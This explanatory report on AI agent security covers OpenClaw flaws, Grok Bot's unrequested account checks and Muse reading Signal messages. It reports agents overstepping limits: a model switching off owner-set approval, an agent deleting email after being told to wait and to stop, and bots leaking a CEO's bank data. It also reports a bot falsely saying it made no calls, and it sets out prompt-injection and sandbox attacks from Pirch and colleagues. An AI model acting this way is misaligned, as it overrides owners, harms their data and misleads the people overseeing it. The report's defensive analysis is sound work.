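Developers and researchers often disagree about whether a successful attack on an agent reveals a flaw. In July 2025, the security company Tenable contacted GitHub about a different attack on Copilot, in which a filename contained the injected instruction. Tenable later published its findings in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, which reports that GitHub didn't plan a fix and considered the problem a matter for Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project before opening it fully.

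OpenClaw's maintainers also reject many reports, including those that show only that injected text steered the model. *OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post apparently by one of the maintainers, counts 109 reports marked critical, of which the project published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. The post mocks reports that amount to "if I already have the token I can do bad things." It says the team needed a rule for sorting reports because sometimes fifteen arrived in a day. The 87 percent rejection rate reflects that rule, and nobody outside the project has checked it.

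OpenClaw's maintainers accepted CVE-2026-41349 as a flaw and didn't close it under the trust model, according to their note on the report, which PT Security reproduces. OpenClaw is meant to let an agent run programs without asking if the owner never turned on approval. But if the owner turned approval on and the model turned it off, the model has overridden the owner, which the maintainers treat as a flaw. In their words, the model "is not a trusted principal", so it has no authority of its own to change the owner's rules.

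They were less consistent about severity. They rated CVE-2026-45001 medium, noting that it wasn't a remote break-in by an unauthenticated stranger, but rated CVE-2026-45006 high, even though an attacker would also have needed to manipulate a model with access to the owner's settings tool. The high rating fits their trust model better, because the guard existed to stop an untrusted model from changing the owner's settings.

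Some researchers base their arguments on OpenClaw's own rules. The report on the chat command says the problem is "not just a generic code smell" (programmers' slang for untidy code), because OpenClaw itself reserved the same change for administrators. This argument is strong because it relies on a limit that the project set.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* criticises OpenClaw's design for having one agent both read untrusted material and carry out powerful actions, and for lacking a layer that enforces policy. The second criticism is too strong for current versions, since the gateway enforces tool rules in code and the owner can turn on a sandbox. The first still applies to the default setup, and the maintainers can't resolve it by sorting bug reports correctly.

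CVE-2026-25253 allowed an outsider to get the token with one click, and OpenClaw's design allowed anyone with that token to switch off the other protections. The maintainers are right that someone who already has the token hasn't discovered a flaw by using it, but requiring separate authentication to switch off those protections would have limited the damage even while the leak was open.

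## What does a user grant when connecting an account or a device?

An agent can do things its owner never intended even when nobody has tampered with its settings. The owner may have agreed to more than they realised when they connected an account or granted permissions to the agent's app on a phone or laptop. The most detailed evidence comes from Muse and Grok Bot in the autumn of 2026. None of the cases below involved an attacker.

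### What a consent screen leaves out

Connecting an account takes very little effort. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) describes linking Grok Bot to X by choosing a plug-in from a catalogue and signing in through a browser. McAteer connected Freshdesk, a customer-support service, the same way, then set up a bot that uses that one sign-in to check for new support tickets every fifteen minutes, or 96 times a day.

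Many services handle this kind of sign-in through a standard called OAuth, which works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's company sends the user to the account provider's own sign-in page, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The provider shows a consent screen that names the app and describes each scope in a line or so.
3. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token. The token often expires within hours, but a second credential, called a refresh token, usually lets the company get new ones without asking the user again.

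People usually see the consent screen once, with a particular task in mind. The owner of the example agent might connect a mailbox to get help with that morning's email and agree to let the app "read your email". A typical token with this scope gives access to the whole mailbox, including a doctor's letter from six years ago. It keeps working after the agent has finished the morning's summary, until someone revokes it.

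The consent screen describes the data the agent can access and the actions it can take, but usually includes little about why or when the agent will use them. The provider couldn't easily hold the agent to a stated purpose, because a request for a message looks the same whether or not the task requires it. The provider also couldn't offer a separate scope for, say, messages from the owner's landlord, because it defines the same scopes in advance for every app.

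Providers can more easily separate permission to read from permission to make changes. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) reports that Grok Bot gained read-only connections to bank, card and investment accounts on 26 September. The connections go through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, so Grok Bot doesn't receive the bank password, and users can disconnect at any time. These limits are sensible, but an agent with read-only access can still disclose a user's balances to other people.

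### Permissions shared between agents

Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, used several Grok bots as assistants and gave one access to his bank account so that it could send him a private monthly summary. In October, a Grok bot posted his personal financial report in a company Slack channel under his name. Other executives could see his balance, income and spending for about two hours.

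The finance bot had no access to Slack, but it could communicate with a second bot that did. One of them had the title "CFO", and the other apparently concluded from this that the report belonged in the executives' channel. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the bots sharing one cloud computer. Mac wrote on X that nobody had asked for the post, and he disconnected his personal accounts. His colleagues could see the data, but the explanation of how it got there seems to come largely from him.

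Once two bots can exchange messages or files, together they can do anything either can do alone, plus anything that requires both sets of permissions. Mac would have had to apply Willison's test to both bots together to see that private data could now leak.

SpaceXAI's design makes this easy to overlook. A user who creates a separate bot for each job might expect each bot to have separate access, even though the bots share a computer. According to Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), the bots stop for approval before sending or publishing anything. It is unclear how the Slack post got past that step, or whether Mac was using the Plaid connection. A read-only connection would have been enough for this leak, because the only thing needed from the bank was the figures.

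### Access while nobody is using the agent

An agent may also use a connection when its owner hasn't asked for anything. NewCore, which sells access controls for AI agents, noticed this because its employees' agents reach work accounts through the company's own approval service. The service holds each request and notifies the owner's phone. If the owner doesn't approve the request within three minutes, it fails.

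NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports on two employees' bots, which made 31 unrequested attempts over five days to read data from services including Google Calendar, Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion. NewCore's service held all of the attempts, so none reached the data. Both bots first tried to open a calendar about four hours after setup. One did so while its owner's laptop was closed, which was possible because the checks started on the company's servers.

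NewCore set up the second account to confirm what it had seen on the first. According to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*, the employee gave the bot several limited jobs one afternoon, such as reviewing code changes and sending a summary to Slack, and approved each access by phone. The bot offered four times to do further work without being asked each time, such as preparing a morning review or accepting meeting invitations. The employee declined every offer.

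The last conversation ended at 4:14 p.m. At 7:46 the next morning, the employee's phone showed a request to read the calendar. That morning the bot tried every application it had ever been connected to.

Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes this as the bot continuing after being told to stop, which is slightly misleading. The employee had turned down scheduled tasks that the bot offered in the chat, and the bot had replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins." It may have done exactly that, since the background check-ins were a separate feature that nothing the employee typed could switch off. Still, most people who received that reply would assume that the bot would leave their accounts alone until the next request.

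The check-ins also didn't appear in the chat history, so the employee couldn't have discovered them there. When asked, the bot said it had made no calls. NewCore thinks the model probably couldn't see the background activity in its own history either, so the answer was false but not necessarily deceptive. An owner therefore can't rely on asking the agent what it has been doing.

SpaceXAI's documentation mentioned that a main bot checks in on its own, but according to NewCore it didn't mention that these checks could reach connected accounts. Elbadil's *رئيس تحرير* adds that a notice about automatic activity appears during setup, disappears in under a minute and doesn't ask the user to agree. SocialMag notes that muting the bot's notifications doesn't stop the checks, so a user who mutes them to avoid interruptions may only make the activity harder to notice.

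SpaceXAI confirmed to NewCore that the check-ins were part of the product. According to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, NewCore contacted SpaceXAI's support team on 4 November, and eight days later a switch labelled as controlling proactive messages appeared in Cursor's administrative panel. Team administrators can use it to turn off the check-ins, which remain on by default. The reports describe a switch for administrators, so it is unclear whether individual subscribers have one. SpaceXAI didn't answer questions from Ars Technica.

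NewCore has an interest in the finding because it sells the service that detected the requests. Outsiders can't easily check the number 31 because that service kept the only log. But SpaceXAI's confirmation and the new switch are good evidence that the check-ins exist. NewCore says they ran on every account until 12 November and warns that, without a service like its own, the reads succeed. This inference is plausible, but NewCore's tests on the two accounts recorded only attempts. If it is right, many people could be affected, since PYMNTS cites 418,000 weekly Grok Bot users in mid-September.

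NewCore also calls the requests "unauthorized", which is debatable because the employees had connected these accounts themselves. The word fits the second account, where the employee had approved each earlier read for one call only. On an ordinary account, SpaceXAI could argue that connecting the calendar authorised the bot to look at it whenever that might be useful, though the user never had a chance to accept or reject that interpretation.

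Elbadil reports that the bot always asked before making changes in an application, so the check-ins were limited to reading, which removes some of the risk. But an agent that reads email while its owner sleeps can still encounter an injected instruction, and the companies that run the agent may log whatever it reads. NewCore presents both as possible consequences and doesn't report that either harmed the two employees.

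### Permissions that cover a whole device

An access token usually applies to one service, but some permissions on a phone or laptop apply to every app. Android's notification permission lets an app read other apps' notifications, which can include a message's sender and text. On a Mac, the accessibility permission, which exists mainly to help people with disabilities, lets an app read the screen and operate other programs. A separate permission lets an app capture images of the screen.

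In November, Reuters reported how Muse used these permissions. The investigation, carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d!*, describes a Meta employee whose agent reminded her on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. She hadn't connected Muse to Signal and didn't recall being asked. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had access to Android notifications by default.

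Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could get such messages. They asked it to read Signal messages on three kinds of device:

- On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text through its notification permission.
- On an Apple laptop, it used the accessibility permission and screenshots.
- On an iPhone, the phone blocked the same requests.

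In the two successful tests, Muse didn't use Connector, Meta's tool for linking individual apps. It relied on permissions from its initial setup.

Muse read the Signal messages after the receiving device had decrypted them for its owner. It didn't break Signal's encryption, and IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that nothing in the findings suggests it did. The sister in the employee's case may have chosen Signal for its privacy, but she couldn't control the permission on the other phone.

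The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show that it could read them, but not how often it does so unprompted. The evidence for unprompted access is the employee's report and her colleague's similar experience. Signal, which helped with the tests, competes with Meta's WhatsApp, but Reuters and AI Now also took part.

Meta disputes that Muse had access without permission. In *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), a Meta spokesperson said that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta also said that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

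Meta and its employees could both be right. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, writes in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026) that Muse encourages users to grant these "deep permissions" during setup. A user can agree to notification access, or confirm screen recording twice, without thinking of Signal. Connector makes this misunderstanding more likely because it lets users choose which apps to connect. Someone who hasn't chosen Signal has good reason to think it is off limits, but the device permission overrides that choice.

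Business Today's *Meta's Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* reports that Muse on Mac had earlier read the technology columnist Jason Aten's messages after he had explicitly refused permission, and that Meta called this a bug. In the Signal tests, by contrast, Muse worked within the permissions its testers had given it, so there may be no bug for Meta to fix.

### The unexplained bank balances

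In a different kind of complaint from the same Reuters investigation, an employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added balances for accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared his bank account with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about childcare they hadn't requested or products they hadn't ordered. One employee called a message about a coffee table "not my conversation".

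Meta says that many of these messages were hallucinations, false information generated by the model, and that it has fixed the problem. According to Ma, a member of the Meta team behind Muse blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, which tended to produce messages about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. This is plausible, since a model prompted to bring up something personal might well invent facts if it has none. A precise figure such as $2,722.58 isn't evidence of a leak, because a model can invent exact amounts as easily as round ones.

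According to Ma's article, Meta confirmed that the messages were hallucinations, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. Meta's records could settle the question, but Meta has an obvious interest in the answer. The Signal tests don't answer it, because they show Muse reading messages on the user's own device. A leak from another customer's account would require a separate failure in Meta's systems, which a user couldn't prevent by choosing narrower permissions.

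One employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. According to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, another said it had signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of the previous $200. These reports are a reason to be careful about letting Muse spend money, whether or not it invents bank balances.

### How Apple, Google and Signal responded

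Apple told Reuters that using accessibility tools for other purposes could put personal information at risk. On 16 November, it released a test version of its next Mac software, macOS 27.3 beta 2, which separates accessibility from broader control of the device and adds permissions designed for agents. Reuters reported that this effectively closed the route Muse had used. However, IBTimes UK reports that permissions granted earlier stay in effect, so the change doesn't protect people who had already set up Muse. It also doesn't protect the many people who haven't installed the beta.

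Google said it was considering giving people more control over what they authorise. Both Google and Meta noted that Android users must deliberately grant notification access. At the end of November, GSMinfo's *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа* still described Macs as the most exposed devices and advised owners to check which apps had accessibility and screen-recording permissions. It also recommended setting Signal to hide the sender and text from notifications, which would keep the message out of the notifications that Muse reads on Android.

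Signal changed its phone apps on 20 November, two days after the Reuters report. TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* reports that the iPhone app now blocks screenshots by default on iOS 27. The Android app turns on similar protection when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the protection off, for example when they need a screenshot.

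Signal's update doesn't block either of the routes that Muse used. Muse got the Android messages from notifications, which blocking screenshots doesn't affect, and Signal says it can't reliably block screenshots on a Mac. Signal designed the update mainly for the assistants built into phones, Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri AI. Klosowski (2026) notes in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that both companies added features over the previous year that can read other apps' screens. Whittaker acknowledges that the fix is incomplete and that apps still need protection from agents such as Muse.

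She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to exclude an app from AI access, including access through notifications and files. Developers might then override users, who may have good reasons for wanting an agent to read a message aloud or answer it. On iPhones, Apple leaves the choice to the user. According to It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*, iOS 27.2 lets users list apps that Siri AI may not read. The list applies only to Siri AI and helps only users who know about it.

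Developers of messaging apps have a stronger case than most for excluding their apps from an assistant's access because, as It's FOSS points out, an assistant on one participant's phone can expose everyone in the conversation. A reasonable compromise is for Signal to exclude itself by default and let each user reverse this, as its iPhone app now does for screenshots, though the other participants would still depend on each user's choice.

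Even a user's full permission may not let an agent use an account, because some companies block agents. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents enter customers' accounts and act for them, and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site.

### Choosing a narrower grant

The cases involve several separate choices, which product designers often make on the user's behalf.

| Choice | Narrower grant | Broader grant | Example of the broader grant |
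|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or making changes | The agent can read messages | It can also send or post them | A Grok bot posted to Mac's company Slack |
| One task or standing access | Approval covers a single request | A token works until someone revokes it | McAteer's single sign-in supports 96 checks a day |
| One app or the whole device | A connector for one chosen app | Access to all notifications or the screen | Muse read Signal without a connection to it |
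| On request or in the background | The agent acts only after a message from its owner | It also starts work by itself | Grok Bot tried to read employees' calendars overnight |
| One agent or several | Each agent keeps its data to itself | Agents share messages and files | Mac's financial data passed from one bot to another |

A narrow choice in one row doesn't make up for a broad one in another. Grok Bot's check-ins only read data, but they could reach every connected account at any hour.

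Narrower access also makes an agent less useful. In NewCore's tests, the employee had to approve each read by phone, which would not work for an agent that prepares a briefing before its owner wakes up. With Dots, OpenAI compromises by letting the agent read but not send or change anything when it works unprompted. This keeps much of the convenience but still allows reading that the owner may not expect.

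SpaceXAI could have avoided much of the problem by keeping the background check-ins off until the user agreed to them. Its bot was already asking the employee whether to set up regular checks, so people who wanted a morning review would have lost nothing. Muse could similarly have asked before using its device permissions to read from an app for the first time, naming the app in the question. The employee with the Signal reminder could then have refused before Muse read her sister's message.

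Disconnecting an account doesn't necessarily end an agent's access to its data. If an owner disconnects a mailbox, the agent can no longer use the token for that mailbox, but a notification permission on the owner's phone may still show it each new email. Disconnecting also leaves what the agent has already read in the transcripts and logs that the agent's company keeps.

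## Which limits hold when the agent makes a mistake or is deceived?

An agent can do damage even when its owner knowingly granted its access and nobody has changed its settings. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email after she told it to wait. No attacker was involved; the agent had permission to delete mail, and only her instructions limited its use of that permission.

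### The deleted inbox

Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check her personal inbox too and suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

The agent began deleting emails instead. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. Almost all the details come from Yue's posts.

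Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a long session reaches the limit, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue believed the summary had left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success with it were little evidence of how the agent would handle the real one.

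Compaction is the likely cause, but Meta's safety director wasn't sure it was the only one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed some.

Yue's "don't action" instruction could work only if it stayed in the text the model received and the model followed it. Her orders to stop had the same weakness. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise was only text in the chat and didn't limit what the agent could do.

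An enforced limit is a check in software outside the model that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model produces. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to a computer's operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, and the program around it is like the kernel, the core of the system that controls what each user may do. A kernel stops a user from deleting a protected file whether the user is malicious or confused, and they argue that an agent's software should likewise enforce its limits regardless of why the model requested an action.

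### Narrow account scopes

The strictest check available to most owners is the scope of the access token, which the account provider enforces. If Yue's agent had held a read-only token, the mail provider would have refused its delete requests even if the agent had lost every instruction she gave it. The same limit applies to a thief who copies the token.

Providers don't always offer the scope an owner needs. Suppose the owner wants the agent to write drafts but not send them. According to Google's documentation for Gmail, the scope for managing drafts also allows sending. Microsoft's permission for reading and writing Outlook mail excludes sending but includes deletion. A confused agent could therefore send its drafts on Gmail, or repeat Yue's accident by deleting mail on Outlook.

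If a token allows an action the owner doesn't want, the owner can use a connector that has no tool for it. This limits the model, which can only request tools that exist, but a program that obtains the token can bypass the connector and do everything the token allows.

For an owner who wants help tidying a mailbox, Gmail also has a scope that lets software move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently. Messages trashed by mistake are annoying to restore, but the owner usually can restore them if they notice before Gmail empties the trash.

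A narrow scope doesn't stop harmful actions that fall within it, so a read-only agent can still leak mail if it has another way to send information out. A narrow scope also makes the agent less useful in predictable ways. For example, an agent that can't archive mail can't clear an inbox.

### Approval prompts

Yue wanted an approval prompt, but she only asked the model to behave as though it had one. With a real prompt, the software holds the requested action until the owner answers, so the agent would have stopped before the first deletion, even after compaction.

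The wording of the prompt would still have mattered. Approving each of 200 emails separately would have been tedious, and a single prompt to "clean up inbox" would have given her too little information. A list of the messages, with one button to approve exactly that list, would have matched what she asked for.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. It gave this as a reason to worry about approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

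The 93 percent figure doesn't measure fatigue directly, because a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless. To measure fatigue, someone would have to mix harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many people approve the harmful ones. The figure does show that users rarely refuse requests, so they get plenty of practice at approving them.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people also stop using approval prompts as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, which suggests that some of them had stopped approving each step and instead watched and stepped in when needed. That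 can work for a programmer at a desk, but it worked badly for Yue, who was watching on a phone that couldn't stop the agent. Users in both studies were mostly doing software work, so owners of personal agents may behave differently.

Anthropic's auto mode gives much of the approval work to a second model. This model receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the emails, files or web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted, which is the kind of mistake Yue's agent made. A second model is a useful check for someone who would otherwise approve everything, but it can also make mistakes, so an owner with an irreplaceable mailbox shouldn't rely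 on it alone.

Approval prompts also stop an agent from finishing work while its owner is asleep or busy, as NewCore's phone approvals did. They are most useful when rare and used for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, paying or deleting.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions an owner has to make. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how Claude Code uses the computer's own security features to confine commands to certain files and network connections, so the agent can work within those limits without asking about each command. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show whether the remaining prompts received more attention or fewer attacks succeeded.

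Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents, mostly with the recommended default settings, and monitored the effects on the computer from outside the agent. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five of the attacks tested the sandbox by trying to overwrite the agent's program code, extract its standing instructions, read secrets passed to its programs, collect stored credentials and change its configuration.

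| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Sandbox attacks that succeeded | All applicable attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off, as by default | 5 of 5 | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 1 of 5 | 11 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Around individual tools | 1 of 5 | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | On, because the researchers enabled it | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |

The comparison of OpenClaw with NemoClaw is the most informative because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. This wrapper blocked four of the five sandbox attacks and stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers reached the two agents through different messaging apps and NemoClaw also filters network traffic. But the difference is large and required no change to OpenClaw's own code.

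Eleven attacks still worked on NemoClaw. One of them, sending messages to people the attacker chose, worked on all four agents. A sandbox around an agent's programs can't stop the agent from misusing a messaging tool that the owner has deliberately given it. All four agents also let one user extract another user's session.

In these tests the attacker could either message the agent or get a skill installed, so the results don't show how likely an attack through a stranger's email is to succeed. The researchers repeated the IronClaw attacks with two other models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, and most still worked, sometimes after changes to the wording. This supports their view that the weaknesses were mainly in the software around the model.

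OpenClaw has a sandbox that the owner can turn on. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the default type is a Docker container, an isolated environment on the same computer. By default, the container has its own folder, no access to the agent's usual working folder and no network connection. A malicious script in a container with these settings can't open the owner's tax return or send it anywhere.

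The owner can still leave important work outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's "non-main" mode, which the project uses in its shortest setup example, confines programs in group chats but not in the owner's main conversation. It would do little for someone who asks for a summary of strangers' emails there. The "all" mode confines every session, but the gateway itself still runs outside the sandbox, and so does any command for which the owner has allowed the "elevated" mode. The owner can also weaken the sandbox by attaching a personal folder to the container.

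The mailbox is outside the sandbox too. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox they never enter. This protects the mail token, but a manipulated model can still get the connector to use that token to send an email. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* warns that there is "no magic sandbox" that removes this trade-off, because an agent with full use of an inbox meets all of Willison's conditions for data theft.

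A sandbox stops some ordinary tasks from working. Without a network connection, a script can't download the software it needs. OpenClaw's standard container also lacks Node, a program that many skills use, so the owner has to build a different container. An owner who gets tired of this might restore network access or share the home folder, and the sandbox would then provide little protection.

### What changed in OpenClaw 2.0

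The setup program in OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, now stops any network installation that would expose the agent without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). The release also added shared sessions, in which an owner can let other people read, suggest changes or take part, but OpenClaw doesn't present these controls as a security boundary.

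The update doesn't seem to have turned the sandbox on by default. OpenClaw's documentation from May and its documentation for the June version both list the default as off. Under the project's current trust model, written after 2.0, a single owner's agent still runs programs directly on the computer without approval prompts.

Secrets are better protected than before, but the protection depends on how the owner stores them. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes a store for passwords and keys whose protected entries the owner can replace but never view again. When the agent needs a new key, it can open a masked prompt where the owner types the value, which goes straight into the store. The key never enters the chat or the model's input, whereas some skills have asked owners to paste keys and card numbers into a conversation. The store also has a second type of entry that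 the agent can read in full, so the owner has to choose the right type.

OpenClaw's secret store isn't encrypted. OpenClaw acknowledges that it keeps the secrets in an ordinary database, protected by file permissions that exclude other users of the computer. Full-disk encryption, which OpenClaw recommends, protects the database if the laptop is stolen. But neither file permissions nor disk encryption protects it from a program that runs under the owner's account while the owner is logged in. With the sandbox off, the agent's programs normally run under that account, so a malicious skill's script could probably read secrets that are withheld from the model. OpenClaw suggests a separate password manager, such as 1Password, for owners who need stronger isolation.

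### Rules about where data may go

Scopes and sandboxes limit where an agent can act. They don't distinguish between sending the owner's lunch order and passwords if both go through the same tool. To tell them apart, the software has to track what the data is, where it came from or where it is going.

The simplest version is an allowlist of destinations the agent can reach. Thoughtworks calls this the most underrated control for agents, because an agent that can reach the whole internet can send data anywhere. An agent that only needs a calendar service and a weather site doesn't need access to other sites. However, an allowlist works poorly for web research, where the owner doesn't know in advance which sites will be useful.

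OpenClaw has a more precise rule for keys, but it is off by default. Under this rule, the agent's program receives a placeholder instead of the real key. When the program contacts a service, a component of the gateway replaces the placeholder with the key only if the owner has approved that exact destination for that key. If the program sends the placeholder to a criminal's server, the criminal can't use it.

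The same component can limit general traffic to approved sites, but OpenClaw warns that a program can bypass it by connecting directly. The placeholder still protects the key in that case, but not other data. The scheme works only for programs running outside the sandbox, so an owner can't use it and the sandbox together for the same program.

#### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed a rule that needs no tracking at all. Its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to give an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

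- it processes input that an attacker might control;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all of the listed properties should have supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is close to Willison's test, but it also covers changes the agent can make, such as deleting mail. Yue's agent had every property, so under the rule it would have needed the approval step that she tried to create with an instruction.

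The rule is easy to apply and makes people ask the right question before they connect a second account, but it is less reliable as a guarantee. Willison objected that an agent without private data can still do harm if it reads strangers' text and can change things. For example, text on a web page might cause the agent to wreck the files it is working on. Falling back on human approval also brings back approval fatigue. And if the agent keeps its memory between sessions, an instruction planted in one session can take effect in another that looks safe on its own.

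#### Separating the plan from the data

A more ambitious approach is to keep strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle. Suppose the owner asks CaMeL to accept the village cake sale invitation, in which a stranger has hidden a request for the lemon cake recipe.

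1. A planning model reads only the owner's request. It writes a short program that finds the invitation, gets the organiser's address and sends an acceptance.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invitation and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a set of rules. One rule might be that private files can go only to people who already have access to them.

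The planning model never receives the request for the recipe, so the program contains no search for one. The stranger might still fool the second model, but the worst that model can do is return a wrong address, in which case someone else learns that the owner likes cake sales.

Rules like these can also stop requests that contain no trick. In the Varonis experiment, an agent sent passwords to "Dan" because he asked politely. A rule that internal passwords may go only to company addresses would have blocked the email to his outside account, even if nobody recognised him as a fraud.

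CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated test set covering email, banking, travel and similar work, with provable security. A system without the defence completed 84 percent. The 7-point loss is modest given the guarantee that the software will follow its rules, but somebody still has to write rules that match what the owner wants. If the rules are too strict, the system has to ask the owner about harmless actions, and approval fatigue becomes a problem again.

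The design also works less well when the agent's task depends on what the messages say, because less of the work can be fixed in advance. "Accept the invitation" can become a program before anyone opens the email, but "Answer anything urgent" can't be planned in detail until the agent has read the messages.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which normally have to look at each page before choosing the next click. The planning model plans the whole task beforehand, with branches for the different screens that might appear. On a standard test of computer use, the system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, so it lost much more than it did on AgentDojo. An attacker could also use a new method, altering a page so that the agent took the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

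None of the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied works this way, so for now most owners have to approximate it by dividing the work between agents with different access.

### The example agent, reconfigured

The example agent combines mail, cloud storage, web browsing, programs and skills. Its owner can keep most of the convenience by splitting it up.

The first agent reads mail and cloud storage and writes drafts. Its mail connector has no tool for sending or deleting mail, and the agent can't browse, run programs or install skills. A second agent browses the web in a sandboxed browser that isn't signed in to any account. A third runs programs in a sandbox with no network access and no personal files. If a program needs a file, the owner copies in only that file.

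The agents can't message each other or read each other's transcripts, because shared access would undo the separation, as it did with the Grok bots that leaked a chief executive's finances. No agent can change its own settings. On OpenClaw, running separate gateways under separate user accounts is a safer way to keep the agents apart than running all three on one gateway.

The morning routine is nearly the same. The owner asks for a summary, gets one with drafts for the urgent messages, and sends each draft from the ordinary mail program. Some attacks now fail and others remain:

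| What happens | Original agent | Reconfigured agents |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email asks for the recipe | The agent can send it | The recipe can appear in a draft, and leaves only if the owner sends it |
| "Dan" asks for passwords | The agent can send them | A draft with the passwords waits for the owner |
| A web page contains hidden instructions | The agent can put private mail into a web address | The browsing agent has no mail to leak, but can report false information |
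| A skill's script is malicious | It can open files and credentials on the laptop | It can reach only the files in its sandbox |
| An email plants a false preference in memory | It can influence later emails | It can influence later drafts |
| Malware on the laptop copies the mail token | The thief can read and send mail | The thief can do whatever the token allows, which on Gmail still includes sending |

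Most of the remaining attacks also need the owner to make a mistake. This is an improvement, but reviewing a draft is still a kind of approval prompt, and an owner who sends twenty drafts every morning without reading them is no safer than if the agent sent them automatically. Drafts are easier to review than many other approval prompts because the owner can see the recipient, text and attachments together and can judge whether they belong together, such as whether a cake-sale organiser should receive a tax return.

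Separating the agents also makes more work for the owner whenever a task needs both. If someone emails to ask whether a restaurant is open on Sunday, the mail agent can't look it up, so the owner has to ask the browsing agent and copy the answer back. Copying "open until ten" is harmless, but pasting a whole web page would give a stranger's text to the agent that can read the mail.

The new setup does not prevent false summaries. A stranger's email could cause the model to leave out an urgent message from the bank, or to describe a fraudulent invoice as one the owner is expecting. The agent would have used only its permission to read, and the owner might then pay the invoice themselves.

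## What does a security audit of an agent's settings find, and what does it miss?

A configuration audit checks an agent's settings, permissions and plug-ins against known unsafe patterns. For example, it can reveal that other users of the same computer can read the agent's credentials. Because an audit mostly reads files and doesn't test the model, it is quick but can't show how the model will respond to a particular email.

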